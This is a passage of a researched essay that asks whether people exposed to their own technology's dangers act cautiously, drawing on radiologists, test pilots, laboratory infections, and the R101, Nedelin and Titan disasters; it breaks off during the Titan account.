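In 1936 the German Röntgen Society unveiled a memorial at St George's Hospital in Hamburg to 169 people killed by X-rays and radium. Bruce's name is on it, and the society has since added many more. Like a list of reckless inventors, the memorial includes only victims. To learn whether radiologists became safer, epidemiologists had to follow all of them, including those who lived to old age.

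They compared groups using the standardised mortality ratio, or SMR. Older people die more often, so a simple count of deaths would make a group of elderly radiologists look sicker than it was. The epidemiologist instead takes the death rate $r_i$ of a comparison population in each age group $i$, multiplies it by the number of years $n_i$ that the radiologists spent in that age group, and adds up the results to get the expected number of deaths. The SMR is the observed number divided by the expected number:

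$$\text{SMR} = \frac{O}{\sum_i n_i r_i}$$

Suppose a group of radiologists accumulates 2,000 person-years in their forties, when 1 doctor in 1,000 dies of cancer each year, and 1,000 person-years in their sixties, when 8 in 1,000 do. The expected number of cancer deaths is 2 + 8 = 10. If 14 occur, the SMR is 14/10 = 1.4, so deaths were 40 percent above expectation. Actual calculations also adjust for calendar period, because death rates change over the decades.

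Smith and Doll (1981) found that British radiologists who entered the field before 1921 had a cancer death rate 75 percent higher than that of other doctors. Berrington and colleagues, in *100 years of observation on British radiologists* (2001), studied radiologists who joined a radiological society up to 1979 and followed them until the start of 1997. Those who joined after 1920 had, on average, about the same cancer mortality as all doctors (standardized mortality ratio 1.04, 95 percent confidence interval 0.89 to 1.21). But the ratio rose with time since joining, reaching 1.41 (1.03 to 1.90) after more than 40 years. Berrington and colleagues attributed this to the radiation doses received by those who joined between 1921 and 1954, and found no excess among those who joined later.

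That last result is less reassuring than it sounds. Someone who joined in 1955 had been in the field for only 42 years when the study ended, so there was almost no information about the period after joining when the earlier radiologists' excess was clearest. Smoking also makes the result harder to interpret. Doll's lecture covers 2,698 male radiologists, of whom 1,198 had died, 228 of them from cancer. He reported that radiologists had smoked less than other doctors since 1951. Those who started after 1920 had fewer smoking-related cancers than their radiation doses would predict, but more of the other cancers than doctors in general. A ratio close to 1 may therefore combine some harm from radiation with some benefit from smoking less.

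Even so, radiologists' cancer risk almost certainly fell a great deal. Their own exposure was not necessarily the cause, because doses fell for several reasons at once. In 1913 William Coolidge invented a far more reliable X-ray tube, which did much to shorten exposures that had sometimes lasted over an hour. Doctors would have wanted it for the better pictures alone. Newspapers and the armed forces pressed for precautions, and from 1961 British law required them. The limit for radium in the body was based on the injuries of dial painters, who had no say in laboratory practice. None of the mortality studies includes radiologists who set doses without being exposed themselves, so none can show how much more slowly such people would have acted.

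Patients are the nearest thing to a comparison group, because radiologists chose doses for them as well as for themselves. Rollins had urged protection for both, and Italy issued rules for both in 1925, but Britain put operators well ahead of patients. Lambert cites a 1990 estimate by Britain's National Radiological Protection Board that about a fifth of the country's medical X-rays were clinically unhelpful, and that better methods could cut the total dose to patients by nearly half. This pattern fits the idea that people guard themselves more carefully than they guard others. But even a selfless committee would have started with operators, who stood near the tube every day and got no medical benefit, while patients came occasionally and usually benefited.

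## Test pilots: how frequent death became normal and how the risk fell

The early radiologists had to wait years to see the harm, but test pilots' colleagues died suddenly, often in the same type of aircraft that the survivors would soon have to fly. Incidence and effect both held for test pilots, so a pilot who carried on without taking more care either did not believe that the danger applied to him or thought the flying was worth it.

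### The record at Muroc

From 1942 the US Army tested its first jets at Muroc, a remote base beside a dry lake in California's Mojave Desert. The lake bed is a natural runway covering 44 square miles. Early jet engines often cut out in flight, but a pilot who could not restart his engine could glide down onto the lake bed, so the first jet got through its trials without a serious accident.

Later aircraft were faster, more complicated and harder to control. At least 13 people died in 1948, according to the Air Force Flight Test Center's *Ad Inexplorata* (1996), an official history of the base, but the true number may be higher because the surviving records are very incomplete. Howard Lilly, a pilot for NASA's forerunner, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), died that May when parts of his engine broke and cut the control cables, according to NASA. Captain Glen Edwards died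 in an experimental bomber shaped like a single wing, and the Air Force renamed the base after him in December 1949.

The Los Angeles Times' *Test Pilots* reported that about 55 test pilots were killed at the base between the late 1940s and the mid-1990s. If that total includes all 13 deaths from 1948, that year accounted for nearly a quarter of it. The two counts may not cover the same people, because a bomber crash can also kill crew who are not test pilots. Neither count includes the number of flights, so they show how often the survivors lost a colleague but not how dangerous each flight was.

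### The 23 percent figure

The best-known figure for pilot deaths comes from *The Right Stuff* (1979), Tom Wolfe's book about test pilots and the first American astronauts. Wolfe wrote that a Navy pilot who flew for twenty years had a 23 percent chance of dying in an accident. His source cannot be traced. Bohn (2013), in *Not Flying by the Book*, a study of how air forces adopted standard procedures, gives about 25 percent, but he may have taken the figure from Wolfe. The website Fighter Sweep says carrier pilots of the 1950s had a one-in-four chance of surviving twenty years, but it appears to have swapped the odds of dying and surviving.

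It is possible to check whether 23 percent is plausible. In the fiscal year 1953, according to Bohn, 23 percent of the Navy's 14,000 aircraft were in an accident, 423 aviators died, and there were 51.2 accidents for every 100,000 flying hours. (The matching 23 percent may be a coincidence, or somebody may once have confused the two.) Those figures imply about 3,200 accidents in 6.3 million flying hours, and so a death rate $\lambda$ of about 6.7 per 100,000 hours. If that rate never changed, the chance that a pilot would die within $H$ hours would be

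$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda H}$$

A pilot who flew 200 hours a year for twenty years would fly 4,000 hours, which gives a probability of about 24 percent. At 300 hours a year, the probability would be 33 percent.

Wolfe's figure is therefore about right for a whole career at the risk of 1953. Few pilots had such a career, because the risk fell. *Six Amazing Years* (Dunn, 2011) reports that the Navy more than halved its rate of major accidents between 1958 and 1963. The calculation also exaggerates the risk by treating every aircraft as if it carried one person. But it is an average that includes transport pilots, and pilots who landed jets on ships at night were in much more danger.

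### What the survivors told themselves

In Wolfe's account, pilots believed in a quality they never named, a mixture of skill, nerve and judgement. After a crash, the dead man's friends would look for his mistake until they found one, even when a part had failed, and each would conclude that he would have done better. A pilot who reasoned like this could know exactly how many colleagues had died and still not think himself at risk. Mark My Words (2016), a blog post about the book, repeats this reasoning when it applies the 23 percent chance of death to pilots who lack the right stuff. The figure covered all career Navy pilots, including those everyone admired.

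Wolfe's pilots sometimes admired the dead instead of blaming them. In a passage reprinted in The Concord Review's *The Right Stuff* (2020), pilots at Edwards listen to a tape of a man listing the remedies he has tried and asking for another as he tumbles to his death. They nod and silently agree that he had the right stuff. Their admiration gave them no more reason to be careful than blame did, because it treated a brave death as part of the job.

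Wolfe was a journalist writing some twenty years or more after the events. The Air Force Flight Test Center's historian notes in *Other Voices* that Wolfe knew Chuck Yeager, the book's hero and the first man to fly faster than sound, only at second hand. Yeager himself attributed his survival to knowing his aircraft thoroughly.

Gerald O'Rourke, who flew with a Navy night-fighter squadron in the early 1950s, provides better evidence of normalisation. *The U.S. Navy's Transition to Jets* (Rubel, 2010) quotes him recalling that accidents were so frequent that people thought them "commonplace and unexceptional". When the squadron sent four to six aircraft to a carrier, nobody expected all of them to come back. But O'Rourke describes people who were resigned to the danger, and some of his colleagues gave up flying, so they can't all have thought themselves immune.

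The attitude that Wolfe describes seems to have lasted long after the 1950s. After eight Navy jets crashed within six weeks in 1996, an admiral said that in at least three cases the crews seemed to have stayed with the aircraft too long. A former fighter pilot told the Los Angeles Times (*Why You and I Don't Fly Fighter Jets*, 1996) about a dive in 1991 in which his controls stopped responding. The rules required him to eject at 10,000 feet. At 12,000 he was thinking of staying until 8,000 and telling himself that losing the aircraft would end his career. He regained control at about 10,000. He blamed pilots' ego, the belief that "I can fix it", but he also mentioned the inquiry, the likely demotion and the danger of ejecting. A pilot who fully believed that he could die might still weigh those concerns.

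These recollections support Wolfe's account, but they don't show how common the attitude was or measure how pilots rated their own chances. The pilots he describes were partly right, since Rubel says that crew error contributed to most naval accidents. But they were wrong to treat skill as something a man either had or lacked. In 1958 the Navy set up squadrons to train pilots on the particular aircraft they would fly. Bohn reports that the following year, 4 percent of A-4 attack jet pilots who had completed this training had accidents that were partly their fault, compared with 11 percent of those who had not. The Navy did not assign the training at random, but a gap that large suggests that many of the dead had lacked instruction rather than talent.

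### Everest and the YF-100

The YF-100 was the prototype of a new Air Force fighter, and in May 1953 it became the first aircraft to break the sound barrier on its maiden flight. Its maker, North American, tested it first and reported that it was essentially ready for production. Lieutenant Colonel Pete Everest, who ran flight test operations at Edwards, then flew it for the Air Force. He was impressed by its performance but found it unstable at high speed. He recommended substantial changes and further tests before production.

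This pleased neither North American nor Tactical Air Command, the part of the Air Force that wanted the fighter. The company persuaded the Air Force to let a group of operational pilots try it. They had never flown anything like it and praised it without reservation, but they were not trained to find faults in stability and control. The Air Force ordered the aircraft into production. In late 1954, soon after the first F-100As entered service, four went out of control and broke up within a short time, killing two pilots. North American had already built more than 70, and all of them needed modification.

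Everest and the operational pilots had both risked their lives in the prototype, and the operational pilots could expect to fly the production version too. Exposure therefore can't explain why they disagreed, just as it couldn't explain NASA's conflicting estimates of the Shuttle's risk. Unlike Everest, the operational pilots did not know what to look for, and they badly wanted a faster fighter. Moreover, the decision belonged to acquisition officials, whose lives did not depend on it. This account comes from the history office of Everest's own test centre, which concludes that the Air Force needs independent test pilots, but the modifications and the two deaths support Everest's judgment.

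### Apt and the X-2

The F-100A's fault was inertia coupling. A long fighter with short wings carries most of its weight along the fuselage. If it rolls quickly at high speed, that weight can swing the nose up, down or sideways faster than the tail can straighten it. Yeager nearly lost the X-1A rocket aircraft to this problem in December 1953. In October 1954 the NACA pilot Joe Walker had the same problem in another research aircraft, the X-3, and recovered. The X-3 carried enough instruments for engineers to work out the cause and recommend a remedy.

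The Air Force built the rocket-powered X-2 to explore flight near Mach 3, three times the speed of sound. Everest flew it to Mach 2.87 in July 1956 and reported that its controls were only marginally effective at high speeds. Simulations, wind-tunnel tests and data from his flights suggested that it would become severely unstable close to Mach 3.

Captain Mel Apt made his first flight in the X-2 that September. He followed the planned path very precisely and became the first person to pass Mach 3, reaching Mach 3.2. Soon after, the aircraft tumbled out of control and he died. The loss ended the programme before NACA could begin its own detailed research with it.

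Apt had never flown the X-2 when the Air Force sent him to the speeds at which its own evidence predicted the worst instability. A pilot of the kind Wolfe describes might still say that Yeager had recovered from the same trouble and Apt had not. Nobody can now know how seriously Apt took the prediction, but the people who planned the flight had it and went ahead, although they could have given him a slower flight first.

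### Smaller steps and better measurements

The Wright brothers had already worked this way. They took up flying after the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a crash in 1896. In September 1900 Wilbur wrote to his father that anyone who wanted to stay with the problem long enough to learn something must not take dangerous risks. He and Orville flew their first glider mostly as a kite, with ropes to the ground. They made hundreds of glides in 1902 before they added an engine in 1903. No regulator required any of this. Wilbur was cautious because he could not finish the work if he died, which is the reason that optimists about AI expect developers to be cautious. His caution reduced the danger but did not remove it. In 1908 a propeller broke on Orville's aircraft, and the crash killed his passenger.

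The Air Force and NASA took smaller steps with the X-15, the rocket aircraft that followed the X-2. In March 1961 Major Bob White used half the engine's thrust and reached Mach 4.43. He reached Mach 5.27 in June, again on partial thrust, and used full throttle only in November, when he reached Mach 6.04. Even with these smaller steps, he passed Mach 4, 5 and 6 in eight months.

Better instruments let engineers learn more from each step. In the first jet, they measured the force on the pilot's control stick with a modified fish scale. The X-15 sent up to 600,000 bits of data a minute to a 400-mile chain of ground stations, so engineers could watch a flight as it happened.

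Training changed as well. Between the world wars, according to the U.S. Air Force's history of its test pilot school, a newcomer qualified on each type of aircraft with an hour's flying and five landings, and was not expected to exercise much judgement. The Army opened a formal school in 1944. In the 1950s its students studied differential calculus and supersonic aerodynamics, and by the 1960s they needed a science or engineering degree and practised space missions in a simulator. A pilot with this training could explain to designers why an aircraft felt wrong, which the pilots who praised the YF-100 could not have done.

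A modern test begins with a written safety plan, sometimes hundreds of pages long. Occupational Health & Safety's *Service Before Self* describes how a team lists the hazards, looks for their causes and prepares a response to each. If the wings might fail, engineers put strain gauges at the expected weak points. The pilot flies slowly at first and goes faster only when the measurements match the predictions. If the aircraft might spin, the engineers may fit a parachute to its tail. In 2010, the article reported that a test pilot died about once every two to three years.

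The X-15 flew 199 times and killed one pilot, Michael Adams, in November 1967. Investigators concluded that malfunctioning systems had distracted him and that he may have had vertigo. A death rate of half a percent per flight was still high. At that rate, Walker's 24 flights in the X-15 gave him about an 11 percent chance of dying.

The test force that flew the F-15 fighter at Edwards did much better. The U.S. Air Force reports that by 2001 the force had flown more than 40,000 hours over 29 years without a serious mishap. At the Navy's 1953 accident rate, it would have had about 20 accidents, although the Navy's count probably included less serious ones. The F-15 force's record is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 7.5 serious mishaps per 100,000 hours. The Air Force also described the record as unmatched by any other fighter, so it shows the best a test force had managed,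 not what was typical.

### Pilots' caution and institutional rules

Pilots often resisted rules that would protect them. According to Schultz (2012) in *Where did checklists come from?*, American military fliers began using written checklists after a prototype Boeing bomber crashed in October 1935. By the early 1940s the Army and Navy also had step-by-step procedures for flying each type of aircraft. Bohn describes how experienced pilots in every air force he studied resisted these procedures, even in wartime when their lives were at risk. The best pilots had the least to gain, because they already had fewer accidents on routine flights and could beat a by-the-book flier in combat. Beginners also copied them. General Curtis LeMay forced the procedures on American bomber crews, mainly because the bombing campaign was in danger of failing.

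The Navy did not make standard procedures compulsory until the 1960s. Captain Jimmy Flatley, a famous wartime fighter pilot, wrote a severe report on its accident record in 1953, but 535 crew died the following year. Rubel thinks the main difficulty was giving up old skills that marked a man as a good aviator, rather than learning new ones. In 1961 a Navy magazine was still reassuring pilots that standard procedures would not stop them thinking for themselves. When the Navy introduced a compulsory manual for each aircraft, it had lieutenants and lieutenant commanders who flew the aircraft write it. The rules therefore drew on the knowledge of pilots exposed to the risk, but admirals had to impose them. It is uncertain how much the manuals reduced accidents, because the Naval Safety Center also credits improvements such as angled carrier decks and better landing lights.

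Everest and Flatley were cautious pilots, but neither could make the institution act on his warning at once. In 1972 the Defense Department adopted a "fly before you buy" policy, which required meaningful tests before a decision on production. The policy would have helped Everest in 1953. But it followed the F-111, an overweight and underpowered bomber that arrived at least five years late, and the Air Force complained mainly about that programme's delays and duplicated work rather than pilot deaths.

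## Laboratory infections: researchers who relied on precautions

Microbiologists had more control over their own danger than test pilots did. Most chose which microbe to study and how to handle it, and they could end the risk by choosing a different one. Howard Ricketts, an American pathologist who had studied how ticks spread Rocky Mountain spotted fever, went to Mexico City to study typhus and died of it in May 1910. Stanislaus von Prowazek died of typhus in 1915 while investigating it in a German prison camp. His colleague Henrique da Rocha Lima caught it there too, recovered, and went on studying it. In 1916 he named the microbe *Rickettsia prowazekii* after Ricketts and Prowazek.

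Infection records, like the radiologists' memorial, leave out people who moved to safer work because such deaths frightened them, but they show a lot about how well those who stayed protected themselves.

### How people caught diseases in laboratories

In 1915 the German bacteriologist Karl Kisskalt published 50 cases of typhoid fever that people had caught in laboratories since 1885. Six of the patients died. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023), which summarises older surveys, reports that Kisskalt knew the route of infection in 23 cases, and that 16 of those came from mouth pipetting. Researchers measured out liquids by sucking them up a glass tube, and sometimes got bacteria in their mouths.

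A German safety manual advised against mouth pipetting in 1919. In 1964 the head of safety at Fort Detrick, the US Army's biological research centre in Maryland, still began his list of laboratory rules by forbidding it (Wedum, in *Laboratory Safety in Research With Infectious Aerosols*). A rubber bulb on the end of the pipette does the same job and costs almost nothing, so people gained little by using their mouths. They probably did not believe they would be infected. Most of the time they weren't, and typhoid takes a week or more to appear.

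In 1950 two American microbiologists, Edward Sulkin and Robert Pike, sent a questionnaire to about 5,000 laboratories in the United States, and slightly more than half replied. Their results, published in 1951, included 1,342 infections, 39 of them fatal (about 3 percent). Only 215 of the infections (16 percent) followed a known accident, according to Reitman and Wedum's *Microbiological Safety*. Pike kept collecting cases, and by 1978 he had 4,079 from the United States and other countries, 168 of them fatal. His figures suggested that researchers ran six to seven times the risk of staff in hospital and public-health laboratories. Many of the people who fell ill had designed the work themselves, unlike the men in the lead plants who received the heaviest doses and had no say in the process.

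The accidents people noticed were mostly obvious ones, such as needle jabs, spills and broken tubes. Many of the other infections probably came through the air, because ordinary bench work releases droplets too small to see, which people breathe in. In 1940, 15 of the 153 people working in one building of the US National Institutes of Health developed pneumonia from Q fever, a bacterial disease, within 54 days. Work on Q fever continued, and American laboratories recorded another 80 cases between 1950 and 1963, according to *Assessing the evidence for effective biosafety risk management in Coxiella burnetii research*.

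Pilots could usually find out what had killed a colleague, even if they drew the wrong lesson from it, but bacteriologists who fell ill often could not tell which day's work had infected them, so they did not know which habit to give up. At Fort Detrick, safety staff investigated 90 illnesses on the spot between 1953 and 1957 and still could not explain 65 percent of them.

Knowing how infections happened did not always prevent them either. Wedum lists 51 infections among Fort Detrick staff who studied airborne microbes between 1948 and 1959. He could explain 23, and seven of those involved a violation of existing regulations, such as working at an open bench or entering an animal room without a respirator. The person who broke the rule may not always have been the one who fell ill. In two cases, somebody had turned off the ventilation in a safety cabinet. Still, these violations happened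 among people who worked with some of the most dangerous microbes in the country and had a safety department to remind them of the danger.

### Cabinets, vaccines and containment levels

A safety cabinet is an enclosed workspace whose own air supply draws droplets away from the worker and through a filter. For the most dangerous work, Fort Detrick used a line of gastight cabinets that staff reached into through fixed gloves. It also vaccinated its laboratory staff whenever vaccines were available.

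How much each precaution achieved is hard to say. Deaths from bacterial infections fell sharply after laboratories adopted a new type of open-fronted cabinet in the 1960s. But Pike noted that 96 percent of the brucellosis and typhoid cases in his collection dated from before 1955, which means that much of the decline in those two diseases came before the new cabinets. By then antibiotics were available, and typhoid had become less common in the general population, so laboratories had fewer samples to handle.

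Vaccines made the work safer for laboratory staff, and so gave them less reason to be careful. Wedum ranked experiments by risk, and he placed a disease lower on the scale, with simpler precautions, if it had an effective vaccine or treatment. This makes sense if the aim is to protect the staff, but people living near the laboratory had usually not been vaccinated. That hardly mattered for many of the diseases on his list, because people rarely catch them from each other, though it would matter a great deal for smallpox.

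Modern laboratories match their precautions to the microbe using four biosafety levels, each with stricter procedures, protective equipment, waste treatment and building design than the last. Precautions therefore depend less on how frightening a researcher judges a microbe to be. The levels may also help once something has gone wrong. In *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, Dhawan, Lim and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,126 incidents and found that higher containment was protective in their regression models. However, it contributed little to predicting outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Century-long analysis of biosafety incidents identifies strongest predictors of outbreaks, deaths*. The study covers only incidents that happened, so it can't show how many the levels prevented.

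Laboratories below the top biosafety levels have often added a precaution only after somebody fell ill. In one American case, a technician caught meningococcal disease, a bacterial infection that can kill within a day, while working with the bacteria on an open bench, as the laboratory's protocol allowed. Afterwards the laboratory continued the work but moved it into a cabinet, replaced its glass pipettes with cotton swabs and offered staff the vaccine. Biologists have occasionally agreed to pause a whole line of research, as they did with some recombinant-DNA experiments in 1974, but a laboratory infection normally led to a change of equipment or procedure.

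That technician was not unusual. A medical epidemiologist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said that in nearly all the laboratory cases of the disease he had studied, the staff had handled the bacteria outside a cabinet. He added that this did not prove the cause. If nearly everyone worked outside a cabinet, nearly all the patients would have done so whether or not cabinets help. *Lab workers face risk of deadly meningitis*, a trade-press article, reports that about half of such patients died.

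### Recent counts and the missing rate

| Count | Period | Infections | Deaths | Deaths per 100 infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulkin and Pike (US) | about 1930 to 1950 | 1,342 | 39 | 2.9 |
| Pike (US and other countries) | to 1978 | 4,079 | 168 | 4.1 |
| Blacksell and colleagues (worldwide) | 2000 to 2021 | 309 | 8 | 2.6 |
| Dhawan and colleagues, 2025 (worldwide) | 2000 to 2024 | 712 | at least 13 | at least 1.8 |

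Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69 percent of the 309 infections they counted to procedural errors, a broad category that includes both poor training and sniffing a culture dish. Half of the infections were with one kind of *Salmonella*. About four in five involved microbes in the second of four risk groups, which usually cause treatable infections, and only three involved the most dangerous group. Blacksell and colleagues suggest that people may take less care with microbes they consider mild, which would fit the idea that researchers are careful when they are at risk themselves. But they also point out that far more people work with the milder microbes, and that stricter rules apply to the more dangerous ones.

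*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), a review by some of the same researchers, found more than twice as many infections. It counted 276 infections and eight deaths in research laboratories, and 227 infections and five deaths in clinical laboratories. In both, the main risk factors were needlestick injuries and ineffective use of protective equipment or containment. Experience seems to offer limited protection. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) examined nine infections and found that most of the people concerned were highly educated and had worked with pathogens for years. Many laboratory workers fit that description, though, so nine cases can't show whether these people were more or less careful than beginners.

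The best comparison comes from a 2011 outbreak in which *Salmonella* from teaching and clinical laboratories made 109 people ill across 38 American states and killed one. CDC investigators compared teaching laboratories that had infections with others that had none, and found similar facilities and safety policies in both. But students in the laboratories without infections were more familiar with the safety training and with the symptoms of the disease. Both groups were exposed, so the difference in infections may come from how well students understood the danger.

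These counts cannot be turned into a rate. The number of infections that reach the records, $C$, depends on three other quantities:

$$C = r \times N \times \lambda$$

Here $N$ is the total years people spent working with dangerous microbes, $\lambda$ is the true number of infections per year of work, and $r$ is the share of infections that are reported. Only $C$, the number of reported infections, is known. It fell from 1,342 to 309 between two periods of about twenty years. If the amount of work grew fivefold and the share reported stayed the same, the true rate fell by about 95 percent. If the share reported also fell to a twentieth of its earlier level, the true rate hardly changed. The share probably did fall considerably, because Sulkin and Pike wrote to laboratories to ask about unpublished cases, whereas Blacksell and colleagues had to rely on journals, databases and news reports.

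Laboratory workers may not report an infection because they fear blame or because they do not know they caught it at work rather than, say, from a restaurant meal. Of 102 laboratories in a survey conducted after Sulkin and Pike's, 73 kept no written record of infections and 92 kept none of accidents. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* concludes that every existing list is incomplete, partly because the published cases depend on self-reporting. Serious cases are the most likely to be published, so the death rates in the table are probably too high.

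Infection rates are available for a few groups of researchers. American law requires laboratories to report infections with especially dangerous microbes known as select agents. About 10,000 researchers had access to them between 2004 and 2010, and eight caught one. None of the eight died or infected anybody else. If all 10,000 had access for the whole seven years, that is about one infection for every 9,000 years of work. These researchers worked under background checks, inspections and legal penalties as well as the fear of falling ill, and we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed to the low rate.

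### SARS and the public

Most people who catch an infection in a laboratory do not pass it on. The literature from 1979 to 2015 records more than 2,300 symptomatic laboratory infections, but only 19 people outside the laboratory caught the disease directly from a worker. SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread through Asia and to Canada in 2003, was more likely to be passed on. The epidemic ended that July, and within nine months researchers in three places had caught the virus at work. Blacksell and colleagues blame procedural errors for all three escapes.

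| Place | Date | People exposed | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | August 2003 | 84 | 1 |
| Taiwan | December 2003 | 74 | 1 |
| Beijing | April 2004 | 747 | 11 |

The researcher in Singapore was working with West Nile virus and did not know that he was being exposed to SARS, so fear of SARS could not have protected him. According to *Tracking the Threat, 50 Years of Laboratory-Acquired Infections* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Rojas-Chinchilla et al., 2025), two people in Beijing caught SARS from experiments with the live virus, and nobody recognised their illness in time to stop it spreading to nine others. One of the two was a graduate student whose mother nursed her, caught the disease and died.

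The risk to researchers themselves gave the public some protection. SARS killed about one in ten people known to have caught it, and any precaution that kept a researcher from catching it also protected her family and the passengers on her train. But this protection was weak, because a purely self-interested researcher takes only as much care as protecting her own life justifies, and in Beijing hundreds of other people were at risk. Once a researcher was infected, the public's safety depended on how quickly she or her doctors suspected SARS.

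Some accidents endanger the public but not the staff. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus leaked from old, damaged drains at Pirbright in England and infected nearby farms. The virus hardly ever harms people, so the staff were at almost no risk. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people caught brucellosis. In a 2026 analysis, Dhawan and colleagues found that whether someone died depended mainly on how deadly the microbe was, whereas outbreaks depended more on how the laboratory operated. CIDRAP reports that the strongest predictor of an outbreak was failure to kill a microbe completely before handling it, with odds about 100 times higher than for the comparison accidents. Ratios that large usually come from few cases, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. This failure was also strongly linked to deaths, so the two kinds of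 harm overlap.

The influenza epidemic of 1977 may be the most extreme case. The virus closely resembled strains from around 1950, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. It mostly infected people under about 21, who were unborn or very young when related strains last circulated. If the virologists are right, most of the scientists senior enough to have approved the work were probably immune.

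## Leaders aboard their own machines: R101, the Nedelin disaster and Titan

Lord Thomson, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin and Stockton Rush each had the authority to halt a dangerous project, and each died on board or a few steps away when it failed. They clearly shared the risk, unlike the senior virologists of 1977, whom immunity may have protected. It is harder to establish whether they believed in the danger, because people who feared it and people who dismissed it might have behaved in the same way.

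### R101

R101 was a British government airship, held up by hydrogen in a row of gasbags inside a metal frame. Thomson, the air minister, wanted it to open a passenger route to India. But the airship was so heavy that, even with no passengers or freight, it could not lift enough fuel to reach Egypt. Its designers let out the wires around the gasbags so the bags could hold more hydrogen, and in the summer of 1930 they cut the ship in two and inserted an extra section.

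The looser gasbags rubbed against the frame and leaked. In July 1930 Frank McWade, the government inspector on site, wrote that he could not recommend renewing the ship's permit to fly. His superior consulted the director of airship development, Wing Commander Colmore, who replied that padding would solve the problem. The warning went no higher, so Thomson probably never saw it.

Officials had planned a 24-hour trial of the lengthened ship but settled for about 17 hours, on October 1 and 2, in calm weather. An oil cooler failed, so the crew never ran the engines at full speed. Leonard Bairstow, whom *The R101 Story* (2025) lists as a professor on the Airworthiness of Airships Panel, had not finished his written report when the Air Ministry issued the certificate.

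The date held largely because of Thomson's schedule. He meant to fly to India and be back in London by October 20 for a conference of the empire's prime ministers. In July he had accepted one more delay for the alterations, but he insisted on keeping to the programme after that because he had made his plans accordingly. On October 2 he told his officials not to let his impatience influence them, but none of them asked for a postponement.

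R101 left its base at Cardington on the evening of October 4, in worsening weather. Soon after 2 a.m. it hit a hill near Beauvais in France and burned. Of the 54 people on board, 48 died, including Thomson, Colmore and the head of civil aviation, Sir Sefton Brancker. The Ashburton Guardian's *The R101 Disaster* (1931) noted that the ship's designer, Colonel Richmond, also died.

A court of inquiry under Sir John Simon concluded unanimously, by elimination and experiment, that a forward gasbag had suddenly lost gas while a strong down-current was pushing the ship towards the ground (The Spectator's *The R101 Report* (1931)). Newspapers had predicted that the court would clear Thomson and the Air Ministry. It did not accuse Thomson of recklessness, but it found that R101 would not have started that evening if reasons of public policy had not made the flight seem so desirable.

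Thomson is widely quoted as calling the ship as safe as a house, except for the millionth chance. If he meant it, he was at least as confident as NASA's managers were about the Shuttle. But Colmore and Richmond knew about the leaks and the short trial, and they boarded too, so the minister's ignorance can't be the whole explanation. The first officer, Noel Atherstone, wrote in his diary just before departure that there were many unknown factors and that luck would play a conspicuous part. He went anyway, as a ship's officer was expected to.

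Thomson's presence may also have made it harder to object. In a story told long afterwards, Brancker raised doubts and Thomson told him he need not come if he was afraid. The exchange may be invented, but a minister risking his own life would understandably have been hard to contradict. His presence was certainly good publicity. He posed for the cameras at the top of the mooring mast, and the newsreel text held by Learning on Screen describes the party going aboard "full of confidence", though its author wrote after the crash and could not have known what each passenger felt.

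### Nedelin at the launch pad

Nedelin commanded the Soviet Union's missile forces and oversaw a new intercontinental missile, the R-16. He and its designer, Mikhail Yangel, wanted a successful launch in October 1960 as an early present to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution (Amusing Planet's *Nedelin Catastrophe* (2023)). The R-16's two propellants, which Soviet engineers called "devil's venom", were corrosive and poisonous, and they ignited on contact with each other.

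On October 23, with the rocket fuelled, electrical faults made the propellant pumps malfunction. The safe course was to drain the tanks before making repairs. Nedelin refused because this would have delayed the launch by at least several hours, and he ordered the men to work on the fuelled rocket, according to *Nedelin Disaster*, an account on an aerospace website. The next day he went to the pad to find out what was taking so long and sat in a chair within 15 to 20 metres of the missile (RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*). During the final work, the second-stage engine fired and ignited the full tanks beneath it. The exact death toll is unknown, but The Space Review gives a range of 60 to 150. Yangel survived because he had gone into a bunker to smoke.

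Nedelin cannot have been ignorant in the way Thomson may have been. Draining the tanks was the obvious precaution, and he personally overruled it. Waiting would have removed nearly all his own risk, and would have taken only a few hours and perhaps caused some embarrassment. The Kremlin had reportedly called at least twice that day to ask when the rocket would fly. If he had thought an explosion likely, he would hardly have sat down beside the rocket just to avoid delay and embarrassment. He most likely thought that the risk was small, or that an officer ought not to show concern about it.

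The evidence about Nedelin's motives is poor because the Soviet government announced that he had died in a plane crash, and witnesses could not speak openly for decades. His closest associates defended his trip to the pad as dedication to the programme, while other veterans said he only distracted the staff and made the pad less safe. Either way, his presence put more people in danger, because his many subordinates followed him there and junior officers could not easily leave while a marshal sat and watched. After the explosion, Khrushchev reportedly asked the missile's designer, Yangel, why he was still alive, so a Soviet designer who kept a sensible distance risked looking like a coward.

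### Titan's hull and its alarm

Far better evidence exists for the submersible Titan, which imploded on June 18, 2023 on its way to the wreck of the Titanic. The implosion killed Rush, the pilot and chief executive of Titan's maker, OceanGate, along with the Titanic expert Paul-Henri Nargeolet and three paying passengers: Hamish Harding, Shahzada Dawood and Dawood's 19-year-old son, Suleman. Two US agencies investigated. The Coast Guard published its *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) in August, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) in October.

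Other submersibles that dive this deep usually carry two or three people. Rush wanted to carry five, and he chose carbon fibre for the main part of the hull because it is lighter than steel or titanium. A light hull needs less added buoyancy, and more kinds of ship can launch it. OceanGate's contractors wound carbon-fibre tape into a cylinder about eight feet long, with a five-inch-thick wall of five layers bonded one on top of another. Staff glued a titanium ring to each end and bolted a titanium dome to each ring.

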